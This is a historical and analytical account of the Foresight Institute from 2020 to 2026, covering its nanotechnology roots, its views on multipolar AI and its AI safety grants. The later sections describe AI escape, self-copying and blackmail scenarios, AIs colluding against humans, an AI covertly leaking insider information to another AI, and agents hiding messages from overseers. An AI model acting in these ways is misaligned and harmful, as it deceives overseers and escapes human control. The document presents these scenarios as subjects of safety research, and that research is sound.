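# The Foresight Institute under Allison Duettmann: from nanotechnology to AI safety funding, 2020–2026

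## From nanotechnology to a new president, 1986–2020

The Foresight Institute is a San Francisco non-profit that supports research on technologies its staff expect to matter greatly for the long-term future. Christine Peterson, K. Eric Drexler and James C. Bennett founded it in 1986 to promote molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build materials and machines by placing atoms or molecules precisely. It later expanded into biotechnology, neurotechnology, space and artificial intelligence. Allison Duettmann became president in 2020 and was later chief executive until October 2026. Under her, the institute became a funder of AI safety, which is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including unintended harm.

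### The founding idea and its critics

Drexler, an engineer by training, started from biology. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins small molecules one after another in an order set by genetic instructions. In a 1981 paper, Drexler argued that people could build artificial machines with the same ability, and in 1986 he presented the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation*. The book's central device was the molecular assembler, which would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to a chosen spot on the workpiece, so that the position of the tool determined which bond formed. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they happen to meet. The designs in Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) used no water or enzymes and resembled factory machinery more than living cells.

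Many of Foresight's first members came from the L5 Society, which campaigned for space settlements. In 1991 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor paid for two offshoots, one for research on molecular manufacturing and one for constitutional questions that new technology raises. Since 1993 the institute has awarded the Feynman Prize for advances in nanotechnology. It also offers $250,000 to whoever first builds both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale circuit that adds eight-bit numbers.

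The best-known attack on the founding idea came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a cage-shaped carbon molecule. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley raised two objections. He called the first the problem of fat fingers. An atom in a reaction interacts with all of its neighbors, he argued, so an assembler would have to control many atoms at once, and the arms needed for this, themselves made of atoms, would not fit into the space. The second problem, sticky fingers, was that the atom being moved would often bond to the arm and fail to release.

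Drexler and several co-authors replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine could fix one in place and carry the other on a single tip. They also pointed to the ribosome, which builds precise molecules and has neither problem. In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* published the final exchange. Smalley now granted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that known enzymes work in water, where chemistry cannot make a silicon crystal or steel. Drexler answered that his machines would use no enzymes, and that mechanical positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley thought most reactions forced this way would give the wrong product. The dispute had narrowed to whether positioning alone could steer a wide enough range of reactions outside water. Neither man could point to a working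 assembler or to a proof that one was impossible.

The US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, but the funds went largely to materials science and very small devices. Smalley's first article appeared a year later, so the quarrel can't have started this shift, though a Nobel laureate's verdict probably reinforced it. In 2004 the journalist Ed Regis wrote in *Wired* that Drexler had been pushed to the margins of a field he had helped to create. The Stanford biophysicist Steven Block wanted nanoscience to keep its distance from the futurists around Foresight because of what he called the "giggle factor". Even within the institute's own circle, a 2017 paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, still placed the most advanced stage of nanotechnology, fast manufacturing with atomic precision, decades in the future.

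### The succession

The best record of who ran Foresight in these years is its Form 990, the public tax return that a US non-profit files each year. *The Foresight Institute*, a page by the news organization ProPublica, collects these returns and lists officers' names from 2013 onward. Paul Melnyk was then the unpaid president, and Peterson was listed as past president. Melnyk held the title until 2016, when Julia Bossmann, who had studied psychology and neuroscience and worked at McKinsey and Bosch, took over. Foresight's undated press release on her appointment links the change to the organization's thirtieth anniversary and names Steven Burgess, the chief operating officer, as interim president until then.

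Foresight's tax return for 2018 still listed Bossmann as president, though he was no longer paid. The 2019 return named no president. Duettmann was research director that year and was paid $62,000, while the institute took in about half a million dollars. The 2020 return listed two presidents, Duettmann, paid $90,750, and Burgess, paid $43,000. Duettmann was sole president from 2021, and her title changed to CEO in the 2023 return.

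A return lists everyone who held an office at any time in the year, so Burgess probably filled a gap, as in 2016, and handed over to Duettmann during 2020. But Foresight used titles loosely in these filings. It listed Burgess as treasurer in 2016, the year he was interim president, and listed two treasurers at once from 2017 to 2019. A book that Duettmann edited with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, copyrighted 2020, slightly supports the later date, because its biographical note describes her as conducting research and coordinating technical programs and does not mention a presidency. It is therefore fairly safe to date the start of her presidency to 2020, but the month is unknown.

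Duettmann's background was in philosophy. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Allison Duettmann, M.S.*, she completed an undergraduate degree in philosophy, politics and economics at York in 2014, then a master's at the London School of Economics. For her dissertation, she used natural language processing, the automatic analysis of text, to gather rough ethical rules from written sources into a moral framework for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann* gives 2015 as the year she joined, while the Lifeboat Foundation lists her as an analyst at a German consultancy in 2016, though the two jobs may have overlapped.

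### AI before the presidency

AI was part of Foresight's stated purpose before Duettmann held a leadership role there. The press release on Bossmann's appointment describes the mission as promoting the benefits and avoiding the harms of nanotechnology, AI, biotechnology and similar developments. From 2017, Duettmann and her co-authors added a detailed position on AI risk. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper for a colloquium on catastrophic risk that year, is the fullest early statement of that position. She wrote it with Peterson, the co-founder, and Mark S. Miller, a computer scientist who works on secure software.

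They began with ordinary computer security. They reasoned that knowledge of how to build AGI will spread and that some people will release such systems without restraint. Only the rules that other software enforces will then limit these systems, and those rules are only as secure as the computers they run on. Peterson and colleagues held that most of the techniques for secure computing had existed since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which each part of a program can use only the resources it has been explicitly given. The obstacle was a software industry worth trillions of dollars, already built on insecure foundations. They hoped for a "genetic takeover", in which a secure system grows inside the old one without competing with it at first, and later replaces it, much as personal computers displaced mainframes.

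This route is attractive because a mathematical proof of security holds however clever the attacker is. Their best example was seL4, a small operating-system core with such a proof. They acknowledged that the proof assumes the hardware behaves as designed, and that a manufacturer could have built in a trap door. The three authors responded less convincingly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a superintelligent system confined to secure hardware might talk its keepers into letting it out. They said that so much human gullibility did not seem plausible to them, and suggested experiments.

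The second half of the argument is about power. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky feared that one system would improve itself very quickly and take control of the world, and they wanted to ensure that it had the right goals. Peterson and colleagues replied that this amounts at best to designing a benevolent dictator, and that it makes safety depend on settling ethical questions that philosophers have disputed for thousands of years. (Duettmann's own dissertation had attempted that kind of framework.) They saw civilization as already a superintelligence, which solves problems no individual could and serves people tolerably well because most of its dealings are voluntary and leave both sides better off. If humans can constrain the first AGI enough to choose its goal, they argued, they should use that ability to spread the technology among many owners who check one another. Their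 model was the US Constitution, whose framers tried to prevent tyranny rather than create a perfect state.

The argument is serious, but its last step is weaker than it looks. Giving a system a goal and dividing it among many owners are different abilities, and humans might have one without the other. Division also doesn't help much if none of the owners can control their own copy. The paper agreed with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff was more likely than a gradual one, even though its picture of civilization fits a gradual takeoff best. It also acknowledged that trade protects people only while they have something to sell, which must be capital once machines outdo every human skill. It therefore proposed an "Inheritance Day" on which everyone alive would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space.

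Several of these ideas were thirty years old. Inheritance Day and the "active shield", a network of automatic defenses against hostile nanotechnology, both come from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. Peterson and colleagues also quoted the book's statement that "AI systems can control AI systems" to support checks and balances among machines. They took a thought experiment from a 1988 text by Miller and Drexler, in which someone puts a person, a pond or an entire industrial civilization in a box, passes problems and rewards in through a window, and measures its intelligence by the range of problems it solves. Drexler himself had returned to the subject by 2017, proposing to build AI as a collection of separate services and to postpone any single general agent, perhaps indefinitely.

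The ideas behind the institute's later move into AI seem to go back to its founders, but the program looks new. In a post recommending the paper, Foresight Institute described it as partly a look at the institute's beginnings and partly an account of how the founding interests had evolved, which suggests that the people involved saw continuity. That view has some basis, but the evidence from the 1980s consists of a few passages by Drexler and Miller, picked out decades later by members of the same circle who were arguing for the same conclusion. The passages show that the founders thought about AI, but not that the institute did much about it. Its prizes and its name from 2005 to 2009, the Foresight Nanotech Institute, point to nanotechnology.

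The program began with meetings. On August 10, 2017, Foresight brought 22 people to San Francisco, including researchers from OpenAI, Google Brain and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Duettmann's white paper *Artificial General Intelligence: Timeframes & Policy* (2017) reported that the participants' estimates for the arrival of AGI ranged from 0 to 80 years. Those who answered 0 counted civilization, or some primitive existing system, as AGI already. Many participants gave substantial probability to AGI arriving in less than 25 years, and the group did not dismiss the possibility of five to ten years. Because the timing was so uncertain, Duettmann recommended safety work that would be useful whenever AGI arrived, with some extra weight on work that would matter if it arrived soon.

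The white paper calls cybersecurity an integral part of AGI safety. Much of its security chapter cites the paper by Peterson and colleagues, so this is closer to a restatement of their position than independent support for it. Some participants objected that if computers stay easy to attack, a leading developer could slow a rival by hacking, without a war, and gain time for safety work. Others thought such an attack would itself be destabilizing, and the participants did not settle the matter.

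Participants at the meeting disagreed considerably over whether a world with many AGI developers would be safer than one with a clear leader, and they did not adopt their hosts' position on decentralization. Those who favored many developers pointed to the abuses of concentrated power. Others worried that rivals would cut corners in a race. They also argued that if each power occasionally gains a brief military advantage and expects the others to gain one later, each has a reason to strike while it has the advantage. Duettmann recorded that the group reached no consensus.

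About fifty people took part in the 2018 meeting, including staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues wrote it up in a second white paper, *Coordination & Great Powers*, which dealt chiefly with the United States and China. They advised governments and companies to cooperate early on concrete, low-stakes matters, so that they would already have habits and channels for cooperation when the stakes rose. They also proposed reaching out to people in cryptocurrency, who cared about privacy and security and some of whom had more money than the field's traditional funders. They noted that Foresight already accepted such donations. By then, the institute's description of itself put AI first among its concerns. In 2017 it had put nanotechnology first and AI last.

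As part of the same effort, Yampolskiy and Duettmann (2020) edited *Artificial Superintelligence: Coordination & Strategy*, which reprinted ten articles from a 2019 special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. In their preface, they argued for coordination on the grounds that developers who trust one another can slow down when they need to, that historians and political scientists already know something about such problems, and that the race between major powers was only beginning. The journal's call for papers had invited work on centralized versus decentralized governance, cybersecurity and even whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer. The resulting collection was uneven. It included David Manheim on how several interacting AI systems can fail together and Hiroshi Yamakawa on conditions for peace in a society of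 AIs, but it opened with an article on the oversight of tutoring software in schools. Duettmann co-wrote the preface but did not contribute an article.

By the third meeting, on June 20, 2019, the position of the 2017 paper had been developed into a book draft. *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation* (Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, 2019) summarized the draft under the name "Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation". The draft adopted Drexler's preference for many specialized systems but also prepared for the case he hoped to avoid, in which some of those systems begin to act as agents with their own goals. It relied on secure software to keep their dealings with people voluntary, and otherwise on trade. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson later published the book as *Gaming the Future*.

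At the same meeting, the economist Robin Hanson led a session on what could go wrong even if this succeeded. The group ranked its questions by urgency. The most urgent was whether it is really becoming easier for small groups to do enormous damage, as many in the field assume. The second was whether humans would lose influence in a world with many AIs, and a lower-ranked question was whether competition over generations could erode human values or even consciousness. The group had no answers and proposed a systematic survey to find out which dangers came from AI and which were older.

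## Research groups, Existential Hope and the case for decentralized safety, 2020–2022

Foresight held its last yearly meeting on AGI in 2019. Many other organizations had taken up AI governance by then, so Foresight turned to a gap it thought it could fill, between people who work on computer security and people who work on AI safety. In 2020 the pandemic pushed its programs online. *Foresight 2021 New Virtual Program Community President*, a Foresight newsletter from December 2020, lays out the plan for four online groups and announces that Duettmann had succeeded Burgess as president. Burgess wrote in it that he had been president for "these past few years", so he was more than the stopgap that the tax returns suggest.

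### The technical groups

A technical group brings together scientists, entrepreneurs and funders who follow the same field. Members apply to join and meet by video once or twice a month to hear a researcher present new work and to discuss it. Foresight opened three such groups in 2021: molecular machines, biotechnology and health extension, and intelligent cooperation, which covers computer security, cryptography and AI. A fourth group, on existential hope, was open to philosophers and activists as well as scientists. Donors could also take part. Foresight Institute's *Fund Great Futures This Giving Tuesday* (2021) listed a price of $5,000 to become a patron and $10,000 to become a sponsor, who could help design the program.

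Two more technical groups followed in 2022. Foresight Institute's *Join Our Biotech Workshop and Technical Groups* (2022) names Creon Levit as chair of the space group and Randal Koene as chair of the neurotechnology group. According to Foresight Institute's *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans* (2022), each group had about 200 participants by October, and the core staff had grown from three people to eight that year.

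From 2022 the older groups also held yearly workshops. The longevity workshop shows how Foresight wanted the process to work. In May, researchers, founders and investors met in San Francisco for two days, proposed problems they thought their field neglected, and voted on them. They chose the aging of the extracellular matrix, the mesh of proteins and other molecules that surrounds cells. Collin Ewald, Brad English and Foresight's research director, Aaron King, then began planning a separate workshop on that subject, starting from the group's "tech tree".

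A tech tree, a term from strategy games, is a diagram of the steps toward a desired technology, the laboratories and companies working on them, and the problems that remain open. The Foresight Institute built its trees from interviews with experts, so that newcomers and donors could see where to help. By October 2022 it had five prototypes, on longevity, nanotechnology, brain-computer interfaces, secure computing and asteroid mining. These showed only the path to each technology. Although the institute wants to prevent misuse, it planned to add the dangers along the way, and means of reducing them, only in 2023.

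The molecular machines group compiled a public table of existing molecular devices, and its 2022 workshop led to proposals such as a set of programmable, protein-like molecules. With the Methuselah Foundation and VitaDAO, an online collective that funds longevity research, Foresight started the Longevity Prize for neglected areas of aging research. In October 2022, Foresight reported raising up to $300,000 from 6,800 contributors, a figure that doesn't show how much researchers had received. The neurotechnology group held a workshop in 2023 on whole brain emulation as a possible route to safer AI. Foresight Institute's *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023) describes a space technology contest for student teams that build self-landing rockets, with awards from $15,000 to more than $50,000. The intelligent cooperation group's main product was a book, *Gaming the Future*.

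### The Fellowship

The Foresight Fellowship is a one-year program, mainly for young scientists, engineers and founders, who keep their jobs. Fellows get mentors, introductions and a chance to present their work to the research groups. In 2022 they also got paid travel to the workshops and a stipend toward Vision Weekend, the institute's annual festival. That year Foresight arranged its first US visa for a fellow.

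The fellowship is much more a network than a source of income. Impala's *The Foresight Institute*, a page that reproduces program figures from Foresight's 2023 tax return, lists $22,300 in combined spending on fellowships and prizes, compared with $2.3 million for the technology programs. Foresight had more than 75 fellows that year, so this comes to less than $300 each even if none of it went to prizes. Fellows' travel may be recorded under another heading.

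The fellowship program began in 2017 with ten places. It had 15 fellows in 2021 and 40 in 2022. Foresight called the increase a doubling, which doesn't quite fit these numbers unless the 2021 group had grown during the year. More than 150 people applied for the 2023 fellowship.

Foresight's list of fellows' achievements for 2022 includes Liang Feng, a chemist at Northwestern University who discovered "mechanisorption", a new way of using molecular machines to hold molecules on a surface, and Joshua Tan, whose project on online governance won a million-dollar grant from the National Science Foundation. But fellows already have careers when Foresight picks them, so if it chose well, it would have such a list even if the fellowship changed nothing. Foresight seems to have wanted to give fellows more. Its plans for 2023 included small research grants and an oath committing them to beneficial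 uses of their work.

### Existential Hope

Existential risk is the chance of an event that destroys most of what the future could hold. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a 2015 paper by the Oxford philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, defines a counterpart, existential hope, as the chance of an "existential eucatastrophe". This is an event after which the expected value of the future is much higher than before. "Eucatastrophe" is J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better in a story.

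Expected value here means the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a flourishing future is worth 100, every other future is worth nothing, and flourishing has a probability of 10%. The expected value is then 10. A discovery that raises the probability to 60% raises the expected value to 60, so it counts as a eucatastrophe on the day it happens, even if nobody is better off for another century.

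Foresight credits Duettmann with developing the concept of existential hope, but the term and its definition come from the 2015 paper. She built a public project around it, launching existentialhope.com in 2018 as a guide to writings, projects and organizations concerned with good long-term futures. When the online group opened in February 2021, Foresight booked Ord, who co-wrote the paper, for the first talk.

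Beatrice Erkers, then the institute's chief operating officer, turned this into a program. Foresight Institute's *Beatrice Erkers* describes her as the program's co-founder and director. Foresight rebuilt the website in 2022 and started a podcast in which each guest names a possible eucatastrophe, which is then made into a short story and a piece of digital art. The aging researcher Morgan Levine chose scientific proof that someone had been made ten years younger, and Christine Peterson chose the revival of a frozen dog. These answers apply the definition loosely, since reviving a dog would be a eucatastrophe only if it improved the odds for the whole future, but they are easier to picture than a change in probability.

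Later guests included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the physicist David Deutsch. In February 2024 the program held a hackathon on designing institutions for an age of very powerful AI. At Vision Weekends in 2024 and 2025, Erkers led "worldbuilding" sessions, in which people work out a desirable future in detail. More practically, Foresight also wanted to bring together working scientists and people who study existential risk. For 2023 it wanted to pay for the risk researchers to travel to the technical workshops.

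### The argument of *Gaming the Future*

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson published *Gaming the Future* in 2022, first online and in 500 printed copies for donors. In an updated and much simplified version, also titled *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann (2024) presented the book as background to the AI grants Foresight was by then making.

Foresight Institute's *Overview*, a short early chapter by three authors, starts from the premise that people want different things and artificial minds may want stranger ones. It proposes a rule meant to work without settling whose goals are right, which is that interaction should be voluntary, with each party deciding which dealings to enter. People mostly agree to a deal only if they expect to gain from it, so voluntary deals tend to leave someone better off and nobody worse off. The chapter calls such moves "Pareto-preferred", after the economist Vilfredo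 Pareto. It offers this as a rule of thumb, and it can't be more than that, because two people can agree on something that harms a third.

People make their plans without knowing most other people's plans. Prices, property and contracts let them draw on what others know without anyone having to gather it all in one place. The authors think people would lose this ability under a central planner, whether a government or a machine.

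Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the chapter on AI, adds two arguments against a single AGI in control of the world. First, a state that expects a rival to gain permanent control through AGI has a reason to attack before that happens, even if AGI is impossible, as long as people believe it is possible. Second, once such a system existed, everything would depend on its goals. The chapter gives reason to doubt that anyone could predict these goals, because means tend to become ends. Parents, for example, love their children for their own sake, although that love evolved only because it helped pass on genes.

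They prefer a multipolar scenario, a future in which many AI systems and human groups hold power and none dominates. As in the 2017 paper, their model is the US Constitution. They accept that checks and balances slow decisions. In their view, the arrangement has to last only until more intelligent successors can improve on it.

All of this depends on secure software, because a deal is voluntary only if either side can refuse, and someone who can break into your computer doesn't have to bargain with you. The proposal is for cryptography to take over much of what law does now, and Foresight's 2022 report even called law an "outdated tool". Cryptographic rules are easy to copy and work across borders, which is an advantage for handling money and data. But a program can't make a builder finish a house or detect whether someone signed under threat.

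The authors consider AI systems new parties to these dealings. They expect many of them to be specialists that sell services, and they recommend managing them as an employer manages an agent, by choosing them carefully, inspecting their workings, limiting what they may do, explaining requests, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. Each technique compensates for weaknesses in the others. Limits on access, for instance, don't stop an agent that profits from misusing the access it has.

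AI could also make new kinds of agreement possible. Suppose Alice and Bob each want to share work but fear the other will take it and give nothing back. Each could write an agent that releases their work as soon as the other's arrives, and publish the agent's code. Each can then read the other's code to see in advance what the agent will do, so neither has to rely on a promise.

### Object-capability security

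The authors want software built on object-capability security, the capability-based approach of the 2017 paper, in which a program can use only the resources it has been given. Most computers instead keep a list of the accounts that may use each file, and a program normally runs with all the permissions of the user who started it. *Uphold Voluntarism: Digital Defense*, the security chapter of the revised edition, blames much of today's insecurity on this practice.

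A card game may only need to save the player's progress, but on an ordinary system it runs with all of the player's permissions. It can therefore read the player's tax records or delete the family photographs without breaking the system's rules. This is a risk even if the game's maker is honest, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in the game gets the same powers.

On an object-capability system, the game starts with no access to anything. The player, or the program that launches the game, gives it a reference to a single save file. This reference is called a capability, and it both identifies the file and grants permission to use it. The game can't open the tax records by name, because it needs a reference to them. An attacker who takes over the game can damage the saved progress but can't reach the photographs. If the game passes the reference to another component, such as a file compressor,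 that component can access only the save file. Security engineers call this the principle of least authority.

Joining the name to the permission also prevents a subtler attack, which the computer scientist Norm Hardy identified and called the confused deputy. Suppose the game's company runs a server that stores players' files under names they choose, and the server is also allowed to change the company's billing records. A player who enters the name of the billing file may trick the server into overwriting it. If players must give the server a capability for the file instead of a name, the trick fails, because they don't have one for the billing records. In 2023 Foresight launched a prize in Hardy's name for making secure systems easier to use.

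The chapter acknowledges that, under this method, a program can still do harm with the things it was given. It also acknowledges that account-based systems are better at finding and punishing a culprit afterwards, so it recommends using both. Since nobody will throw away the world's existing software, the chapter suggests running that software inside sealed compartments on a secure base. Miller has worked since 2007 on a version of this for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages.

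The work also presents cryptocurrency as a testing ground, because thieves quickly ruin any system with a security hole. Survival is useful evidence of security, but not proof, since a system may have been lucky or too small to attract a serious attack.

### Objections to a world of many powers

One objection is that many competing developers will race and cut corners on safety. Participants in Foresight's 2017 meeting had raised it, and had also warned that rivals with temporary military advantages have reasons to strike. The book uses the second point as an argument against a single controlling AGI, since rivals would have the most reason to fight over that. It also distinguishes competition over intelligence from competition over weapons. In an arms race everybody pays and at most one side wins, whereas customers gain when companies compete to offer better AI services.

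This is a good reply to the fear of war, if states really do give up on dominance. But it is a weak reply to the point about cutting corners, because a company with no military motive could still release a dangerous system early to stay ahead in the market.

Another objection is that attack may outpace defense. The security chapter quotes a scenario by Ord in which an AI hides copies of itself on thousands of insecure computers, takes over millions more, and pays or blackmails people to help it. The chapter agrees with most of this and argues that the threshold of danger has already been crossed, because software attacks cost almost nothing per extra victim and machines can already find and exploit unknown flaws without human attention.

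Their reply again relies on provably secure software, which even the cleverest attacker can't break into, whereas a strong enough force can always breach a physical wall. This is a strong argument for secure software as a goal, but reaching that goal is difficult, and they warn that civilization might not survive long enough to replace its existing software. They find some comfort in ransomware, criminal software that locks up a victim's data for money, because it gives its victims a reason to replace weak systems one at a time.

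The reply also doesn't carry over to physical weapons, against which no barrier is perfect. For these, the authors propose a network of defenses whose operators watch one another. They concede in the last chapter, *Iterate the Game: Racing Where?*, that this departs from the spontaneous order they had praised earlier. It also brings back the problem they wanted to avoid, because a shield able to stop any violent actor would be very tempting to capture.

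The most damaging objection is that the AI systems might cooperate with one another against people. Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, made the case in Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (July 2022), a response to the book and to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued that many equally powerful AGIs would make agreements with one another and then act toward humans as a single power. McCluskey thought the truth lay somewhere between this view and Foresight's optimism, and he found the uncertainty frightening.

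McCluskey pointed out that checks and balances work among politicians partly because politicians are bad at colluding. AI systems may be much better at it, since they could exchange their internal representations directly instead of using words, and might read each other's code and settle on shared goals. McCluskey compared humans to cats, which have done well at getting people to feed and house them but have no say when people cooperate to have them spayed.

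McCluskey also doubted that "voluntary" is a clear enough standard. Computers give off heat, and a large enough population of AIs could warm the Earth until it was hard for living things to survive. Nobody would have consented to that, even though no one had broken into anything. McCluskey rejected the comparison between an AI in sole control and Soviet planning. A company whose employees own shares has nearly a single goal, profit, and may therefore trust them with more decisions. An AI in sole control could likewise let its parts try different strategies.

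The book gave little advice on collusion, so McCluskey turned to Drexler. Drexler had proposed using several competing systems to suggest answers and others to criticize them, keeping no memory between tasks, and telling each system only what its task requires. McCluskey thought these measures affordable but doubted that ordinary developers would bother, and estimated a 50% chance that the measures would provide enough time to find something more stable.

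The online version of the AI chapter now says more about the problem. It describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had inside information about Microsoft it was not supposed to reveal. Asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI inferred the bad news. The passage was probably added later, since McCluskey is unlikely to have overlooked it. The chapter also warns that agents able to read each other's code might "out-cooperate" humans, a drawback of its own proposal for Alice and Bob. It offers no design that would prevent this and suggests that society may have to grow into one.

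They fall back on the economic principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is better at everything gains by specializing and trading for the rest. By this principle, trade between humans and AIs could still benefit both, but humans might not earn enough to live on, and the AIs might not choose to trade if together they could take what they wanted. In July 2023 Foresight brought 60 researchers, including Jan Leike of OpenAI, to San Francisco for a workshop on cryptography, security and AI. One of the problems they worked on was preventing collusion between AI systems.

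## The AI safety grants and the money behind them, 2023–2024

In August 2023, a month after that workshop, Foresight began funding AI safety research. It announced that it expected to grant $1 million to $1.2 million a year in three areas it thought others had underexplored. These were neurotechnology, including whole brain emulation; computer security and cryptography; and safe multipolar scenarios. It wanted projects that could make a difference "within short timelines", meaning even if AGI arrives soon.

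Foresight Institute soon had more applicants than it could fund. In an appeal to donors three months later, it reported more than 80 applications and three grants so far, and thought fifteen applicants deserved money. It later asked for up to $3 million more on Manifund, a website where donors pick charitable projects. By then it had given ten projects a total of $440,000 and wanted to support twelve others but couldn't. It believed the ten could have made good use of $2.4 million. Foresight was raising money, so it had reason to judge many applicants worthy, but the grants were small, averaging $44,000. The money came from a recurring donation of about $1 million a year from a donor Foresight did not name.

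The Manifund appeal also described how the program might fail. The projects could turn out worse than expected, or the three areas could prove irrelevant to AI safety, so that even successful projects would achieve little. To address the second risk, Foresight invited proposals explaining why an area was a bad choice.

### Security

Foresight wanted the security grants to protect AI systems from theft and tampering. Someone who steals a trained model can run it without its maker's restrictions. Foresight also hoped that cryptography would help rival developers keep agreements. Two companies might promise to avoid a dangerous experiment, but each would want to check on the other, and neither would open its systems to a competitor. Some cryptographic methods let an inspector confirm one fact about a system without seeing the rest. A later call for proposals, Foresight Institute's *Security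 technologies for securing AI systems*, adds that human defenders won't keep up with attacks by AI, so they will need AI tools that find flaws before attackers do and mathematical proofs that rule some flaws out.

One of the security grants went to a project at ETH Zurich on threat models, which are exact statements of what an attacker can see and do. The researchers expected to find new attacks on existing schemes for marking AI models or defending them against misleading inputs, because the designers had often not specified a threat model. Another grant supported OpenMined, a non-profit that was building technical infrastructure for the UK AI Safety Institute, the British government's testing body, to use in safety research with AI companies. This grant most closely matches the idea of inspection without exposure. The two organizations signed an agreement, and the British institute announced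 the partnership in a progress report, but neither fact shows what the infrastructure achieved or how much the grant contributed.

The security grant most likely to have led to a published result was for measuring how well language models can hack. The applicants planned to use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They wanted to know how much the models could help criminals, and whether a misaligned model might escape human control by hacking its own servers. The 3CB benchmark, which Anurin and colleagues at Apart Research published in 2024, fits this description well, and Apart Research is among the grantees in Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*. Whether the grant paid for the benchmark is still unconfirmed.

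3CB has 15 challenges based on a public catalog of attackers' techniques. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in computer security, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with a success rate of 73%. That was good evidence in 2024 that the risk was real, though with so few challenges, one or two lucky solutions would noticeably change the score. The result is weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger.

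### Many agents

The multi-agent grants addressed McCluskey's worry about collusion between AI systems. Foresight Institute's *Safe multi-agent scenarios* describes how systems that may be harmless on their own can together produce deception, collusion or a concentration of power that nobody designed. Another concern is the principal-agent problem from economics, in which someone who acts on your behalf has different interests and knows more than you do. If researchers can reproduce these failures in simulations, they can look for rules and incentives that prevent them before companies let such agents deal with one another in the real world.

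Several of the grants followed this plan closely. One funded tests of whether AI agents hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text while a hostile overseer watches, and whether they exploit each other in negotiations. Another supported a computer model of competition between AI powers, for trying out policies. Keenan Pepper's "Embedded Agency Playgrounds" dealt with AI systems that are part of the world they act in and can therefore change their own machinery. Pepper expected very capable systems to gain this ability eventually, and wanted to study it in simple mathematical worlds before it appeared on the internet. Foresight also paid for better software for Intelligence Rising, a workshop in which officials and executives play through possible developments in AI.

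Foresight describes these projects in the words of the grantees' plans and doesn't report the results. It promised a preliminary report on Pepper's work. The choice of questions in this area is sensible, but no finding can be confidently credited to a grant.

In May 2024 Foresight brought researchers together again for a workshop on cryptography, security and multipolar scenarios, which joined the two subjects as the book had. Late that year it opened a fourth grant category, for tools that use AI to automate research and forecasting. Foresight Institute's *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants* also announced an increase in the yearly budget to between $1.5 million and $2 million and a change from rolling applications to quarterly deadlines. Foresight hoped that safety researchers and planners could keep pace with AI by using it themselves. The grantees included a staff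 member of the forecasting website Metaculus. However, good tools for automating research will also help people who are trying to make AI more powerful.

### The Norm Hardy Prize

Foresight Institute announced the Norm Hardy Prize alongside the grants. The prize offers $10,000 a year, paid for by the software companies Agoric and Protocol Labs, for work that makes software easier to use securely. Secure software is of little use if people find it too awkward and work around it.

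The 2024 winners were Serge Egelman, Alisa Frik, Conor Gilsenan and Eyal Peer, for a study of people whose passwords had been compromised. These people often ignore warnings to change their passwords because the warnings interrupt what they are doing. In online experiments, the researchers let participants put off the change by promising to make it later or asking for a reminder. According to Foresight Institute (2024), this made considerably more people willing to change their password eventually, and no fewer changed it immediately. Most who promised or asked for a reminder followed through. Prompts tailored to a person's traits and way of making decisions were up to four times as effective as using the same prompt for everyone.

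Foresight called these four the first winners in its press release, but Foresight Institute's *Norm Hardy Prize* lists Covid Watch, a maker of contact-tracing apps, for 2023. The 2025 prize went to Pardis Emami-Naeini, Lorrie Cranor and Yuvraj Agarwal for a security label for smart home devices, which Foresight credits with influencing an official US labeling scheme. Both the password study and the label are useful work on ordinary security. But the prize rewards existing research, so the findings can't be credited to it, and neither project is about AI.

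### Can brain emulation arrive in time?

Of the three original areas, neurotechnology is the least conventional approach to AI safety. The main argument for it is that an AGI built by machine learning may end up with goals nobody chose, whereas a faithful running copy of a human brain would start out with human values. If people could make such copies early enough, they would have powerful minds on their side when other kinds of AGI appeared. Foresight therefore hoped to make the copies arrive first. It also funded work on brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain directly to a machine, hoping they would let people keep up with AI and supervise it.

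An emulation may not be safe just because it is human. People are not reliably kind, and a copy that can run fast and multiply could make its owner very powerful. But timing is the bigger problem. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the standard roadmap for emulation in 2008, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives their estimate as about a 50% chance by 2064. If AGI is near, as Foresight's call for projects supposed it might be, 2064 is decades too late.

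*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) has two Foresight grantees, Maximilian Schons and Isaak Freeman, among its five authors, but the Fieldcrest Foundation paid for it. Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity and a computer model that fits both.

Mapping has advanced most. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 in the first complete map of a tiny worm's brain to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Researchers have also mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even at $100 each the map would cost more than $8 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a zebrafish's.

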